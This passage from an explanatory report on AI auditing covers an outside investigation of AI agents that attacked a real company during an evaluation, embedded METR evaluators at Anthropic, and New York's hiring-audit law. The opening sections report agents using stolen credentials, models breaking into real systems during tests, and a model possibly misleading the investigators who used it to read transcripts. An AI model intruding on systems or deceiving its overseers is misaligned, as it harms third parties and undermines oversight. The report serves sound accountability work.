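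The repeated visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, it supplied 1,196 more complete records, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An auditor can use the same method whenever a company chooses which records to hand over.

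Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. They also say they could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

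The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, roughly what a level 1 audit might cost. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

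The investigators also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how a more independent team would have worded the report.

OpenAI published its own technical report the same week (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits the company's report with one important new fact and sensible plans for training, supervision and incident response, but found little reflection on its decisions or safety culture. The outside investigators had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims. Goyal and colleagues describe their investigation as the only external one,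 so no outsider had assessed whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

### State and federal law

OpenAI could have refused to give outsiders access. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report only "critical safety incidents". The law defines these narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during an evaluation.

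California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model. As enacted, it did not require an independent audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the auditors themselves. The original SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety measures, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to volunteer for certification, but they could also have looked for the most lenient certifier. The original AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct.

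Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. Companies have also voluntarily pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Because the pledge allows either, a company could keep it by having outsiders test its models without letting them examine its safety practices.

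### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

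The following month, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as well.

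Preparing evidence for outsiders can reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

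On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access than it had for its October review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Because METR had access to the private report, it could calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators there and suggest that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

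The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of such access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what they affected, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

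Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR should not be treated as a check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

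The objection that evaluators lack authority is hard to answer. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, an AI company can stop inviting evaluators, and the investigators at OpenAI admitted that this possibility influenced how they worked. The concern about staffing is also serious. One company's records include 481 million transcripts, and six people would have to delegate most of the reading to AI. The charge of partiality is weaker, because METR took no payment from OpenAI and publicly criticised Anthropic's reports even when Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism.

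The alternative is to have many auditors who work at a distance, with less access but more independence. Goyal and colleagues present the two arrangements as ends of a spectrum, and their experiments suggest that the better choice depends on the question. Distant auditors can measure how a public model treats different groups, but they cannot discover that a company's private estimate differs from its public one. They can also repeat one another's tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

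An outside team can also work across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. To partly solve the problem of redactions, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. At level 3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself, so embedded evaluators would answer to someone besides the company that admitted them.

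### Whether the methods keep pace

Neither access nor independence will help much if auditors do not know what to measure. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on those tests.

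According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reported that its best task-based tests of whether models can automate research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. The company still rated the risk as low but was less sure of the rating. When such tests saturate, auditors have to rely more on indirect evidence, such as the pace of a company's research. The evidence METR saw about that pace often had several plausible interpretations.

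To keep up with rapid change, Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to what it examines. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases when they happen, and monitor a public system's behaviour continuously. A conclusion would expire after a significant change to the system. This would keep findings current, but it would not give auditors a valid test where none exists.

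Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence about risk, because outsiders cannot develop safety standards from expert judgements whose basis they cannot see. This proposal is hard to reconcile with confidential audits, because researchers outside Anthropic would need the kind of evidence it redacted to work out how to measure the speed-up.

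## Surveys and compliance studies of auditing

The doubts about METR's independence concern a few evaluators and one company. Other researchers have surveyed auditors in many industries, or studied what employers, auditors and officials did after New York City's hiring law took effect. Most of the problems they found have more to do with who pays the auditor, who holds the data, and whether anyone has to act on the result than with statistics.

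### A survey of auditors

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) listed 438 people and 189 organisations that conducted AI audits or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 replies. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and the others included many researchers and campaigners.

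About 77 per cent of the auditors said they assessed a system's accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and the same share assessed its training data. Only about half checked whether people could report harm from the system, and 24 per cent checked how the organisation protected whistleblowers. Just 7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools, so two auditors examining the same product might test different things.

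The researchers had trouble checking these answers because auditors published little. They asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation, and four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more. Yet 82 per cent of all respondents thought the law should require auditors to disclose at least their key results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said she could not insist on disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

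The survey asked respondents to name the best auditors in the field, and everyone named by several of them had published at least one audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take this as a sign that publishing increases trust, but respondents may simply have named auditors whose work they had been able to read. Two of the three researchers, Raji and Buolamwini, were among those named, so they were reporting praise for their own work.

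Auditors ranked cost and the lack of willing auditees as their biggest obstacles. Interviewees said company lawyers often preferred not to know about a problem, because knowing could create legal liability. Even when a company agreed to an audit, auditors often lacked what they needed.

| What auditors said they needed but did not have | Share of 43 auditors, per cent |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems by a set date | 65 |
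| Power to require changes before release | 53 |
| Reports of harm after release | 42 |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40 |
| Permission to publish a report | 37 |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35 |

Four in five auditors had recommended at least one change that the auditee did not make. This figure does not measure the share of all recommendations that companies ignored.

A contract did not seem to guarantee access. In the survey, 58 per cent of contracted auditors lacked necessary data or technical access, compared with 50 per cent of outside auditors without a contract and none of the companies' internal auditors. However, the survey reached only 16 contracted auditors and 11 outside auditors without a contract, so one or two people could account for the gap between those two groups.

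Of the respondents, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits, with 53 per cent favouring this only for high-stakes systems and 42 per cent for all systems. Auditors have a commercial interest in such a law, but most respondents had never done an audit. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit. Some feared that a loose definition would attract dishonest firms, while O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. The survey took place before any city had tried such a law. Ninety of the replies came from the United States and one each from Africa, Asia and South America, so the results mostly describe American opinion.

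### Independence and data access in New York

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report interviews conducted between July 2023 and January 2024 with 17 experts and practitioners involved with New York's law. They sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. The interviews can therefore show that a practice existed, but not how common it was.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the required figures and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Some thought an independent auditor could also give advice. Others thought giving advice would compromise an auditor's independence and, because they wanted to advise clients, refused to call themselves auditors.

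Two interviewees also said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than audits, which a client might buy only once a year. Many interviewees had already worked with the companies they audited. One argued that a close relationship improved the audit, because helping a client organise its data gave the auditor better data to examine. The argument is reasonable, but an auditor who hopes to sell more advice also has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. New York's hiring law has no such ban. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, which is hard to reconcile with rules that exclude anyone with a financial interest in the employer.

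Auditors also struggled to get data. The employer must legally obtain an audit, but the software vendor often holds the records and has no duty to release them. Some auditors said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors kept them from getting data they needed. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the records.

Auditors who did get data could choose which part of it to use. One told Groves and colleagues that the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick records with "stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, but a client could benefit from selective sampling even without an obviously dishonest auditor. Suppose a tool has a 50 per cent chance of reaching an impact ratio of 0.8 in any one sample. An employer that asks for a fresh sample after each poor result has a 75 per cent chance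 of a good result within two samples and an 88 per cent chance within three.

Some employers had no data on applicants' sex or race. According to Groves and colleagues, the city's rules forbid auditors to infer these details, but some auditors inferred them from names anyway. One client that had not recorded gender assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. If the client then labelled applicants at random, the audit would hide almost any gap between men and women. Another auditor described clients who thought a system could not be biased if they collected no data on gender or ethnicity.

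Clients' priorities also shaped the work. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients, although the city's law sets no threshold. One said an auditor could not be expected to satisfy the needs of both job applicants and the company. Some audits had useful effects inside companies. One auditor said the process had produced a single document describing the AI system, which helped other employees feel entitled to a say in its use.

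### Why a missing audit proves nothing

To find out how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list based mainly on companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for a bias audit and for the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

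| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both documents. But the researchers could not say that the other 380 had broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, or use one only as a minor factor in its decisions. It might be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that it is keeping private or has posted somewhere obscure. Some of these explanations are violations and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

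The law's wording made this outcome likely. Groves and colleagues recount that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city did. Groves and colleagues still describe compliance as "extremely low", which goes further than the evidence supports.

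Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the students' searches had missed, so the number of posted audits was probably somewhat higher than the searches found. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Some employers may have hidden bad results. Several audit firms told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer removed a report with impact ratios below 0.8 before the study began, but the researchers could not establish why. Only nine of the 386 ratios they collected were below 0.8, fewer than the paper's figure of 96 per cent above the threshold implies. Yet auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths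 rule.

An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose 100 employers have audits, half of them with a ratio below 0.8.

| | Ratio of 0.8 or more | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with an audit | 50 | 50 |
| Share that post it | 40 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Posted audits | 20 | 1 |

The public would see 21 audits, 20 of them favourable, and might conclude that about 95 per cent of tools meet the rule when only half do. Nobody knows what share of unfavourable audits employers actually withhold, so nobody can correct the published figures to account for them.

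Wright and colleagues argue that withholding a bad audit can be safer for an employer than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation, but a published low ratio could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. The one case they cite, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000, which is less than a year of maximum fines. The argument therefore depends more on how unlikely employers thought fines were than on how large the fines could be. Federal agencies have since stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, which should make publication less risky, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

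Even posted audits were of little use to applicants. The students often clicked through almost 20 pages without finding one, and they confused audits with diversity statements and privacy notices. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool. An applicant who understood an impact ratio would still not know whether the company's human recruiters were more biased than the software.

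To reduce the uncertainty, Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. An employer that used such a system without an audit would then clearly be breaking the law. The change would also cover many more tools and raise the law's cost. Outsiders would still need some way to learn which employers use these tools.

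### The state's audit and the city's response

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had received few complaints about the law and took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach".

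The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. The complaint system was one reason for the low number of complaints. The state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. These details come from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits of hiring tools and so may benefit from stricter enforcement.

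The department received few complaints, but this was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Null compliance would have kept complaints low even if the helpline had worked perfectly, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them and cannot tell whether the law covers that software.

The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, so the figure does not mean that more than half of the companies broke the law. The department might also have disagreed about some of the potential violations after a full investigation.

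A shortage of experts does not fully explain the difference. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither to decide whether a company had broken the law. The department also took the 32 companies from Cornell researchers' and the ACLU's lists of published audits, so it looked only at employers that had already posted something. An employer that had hidden its audit or wrongly exempted itself could not appear in the sample.

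The department said it had no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because better complaint handling does little about employers whose applicants have no reason to suspect a violation.

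Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner, taking office in early 2026. WilmerHale reported in November that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In October Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, though much of the department's new activity concerned prices and subscriptions. The department can now search more effectively for employers that post nothing, but its bigger budget is not evidence that it has started.

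### Who should choose and pay the auditor

When auditees choose and pay their auditors, leniency can spread without bribery, because strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones or learn to soften their reports. Barring auditors from owning shares in a client does not remove this pressure.

The best evidence on third-party auditing comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors to measure emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures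 were higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from assigning the auditors. The same treatment would work well for an impact ratio, since a second auditor can recalculate it from the employer's records. A judgement about whether an AI company's internal safeguards would prevent a catastrophe is much harder to check by repeating it.

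In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues draw remedies from finance and other regulated fields, including assigned auditors. They also discuss accreditation, legal protection for auditors, and a central system for reporting incidents. Each remedy addresses a different weakness in the New York regime.

Accreditation would let a professional or public body set requirements for auditors and remove those who do poor work. Groves and colleagues suggest an equivalent of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Accreditation could stop an employer from calling its own department an independent auditor, but accredited firms would still depend on attracting clients.

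In the field scan, 75 of the 152 respondents ranked auditor accreditation last among 13 proposals. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering it, but warn that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists, academics and community groups. A sensible scheme would require accreditation for official audits but not for uninvited investigations, since outsiders like ProPublica have found important problems without it.

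Uninvited auditors need legal protection more than accreditation. A journalist who audits systems told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that legal risk was probably the biggest barrier. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the main US anti-hacking law, but the journalist still worried about prosecution. Clearer protection would help outsiders collect public data, but they would still need a right of access to see an employer's private records.

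Incident reporting would give auditors and regulators evidence of harm that the companies did not select. Respondents to the field scan ranked it third among the proposals, although 35 per cent of the auditors who answered a question about it did not know of it or did not use it. Judging by New York's helpline, an incident database will contain few reports about hiring tools if applicants do not know that a tool assessed them. People would therefore first have to be told when software helps make decisions about them, a proposal that respondents ranked second.

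All these remedies cost money. Someone has to fund the central pool, inspect the auditors and investigate the reports. If employers pay through a levy, small firms may object that they are subsidising the oversight of large ones. If the city pays, auditing competes with other city services for funding. Experts are also scarce, and an auditor assigned at random might not understand an unusual system. A regulator could instead choose at random from a short list of qualified firms, but if the list had only two or three firms, the auditee would soon know them all.

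In the field scan, 73 per cent of respondents preferred several regulators, each with knowledge of its own industry, to one central body. This arrangement would help auditors ask better questions about a medical tool, for example, but every agency would need its own technical staff. New York gave the work to an agency that lacked such staff. A shared technical office could help if agencies were required to consult it.

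### Whether audits reduce harm

None of these studies shows whether New York's audits have reduced discrimination. The field scan records the profession's opinions, and broad support for mandatory audits is not evidence that audits work. The state's auditors checked whether the city enforced its law, not whether applicants fared better. Wright and colleagues say that the law should ultimately be judged by whether it makes hiring less discriminatory, and that null compliance makes this impossible to determine.

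Published impact ratios could rise because employers bought better tools, withheld more audits with bad results or redefined their tools as exempt. Dropping a tool removes its bias from hiring, but the recruiters who replace it may discriminate more, so the employer that gave up automated tools for its New York jobs could have made its hiring either fairer or less fair. The study that the New York City Council ordered in 2026 covers the city's own employees, so it is unlikely to show what happened to applicants at private companies.

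A better test would compare who gets hired before and after an audit, at audited employers and at similar unaudited ones. The city could make the comparison fairer by randomly choosing which employers to inspect first, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories. It would need hiring records from both groups, including employers that say the law does not cover them. Emissions inspectors can measure a factory's pollution even if the owner has not published a report, but the city has no comparable measurement for employers that post nothing.
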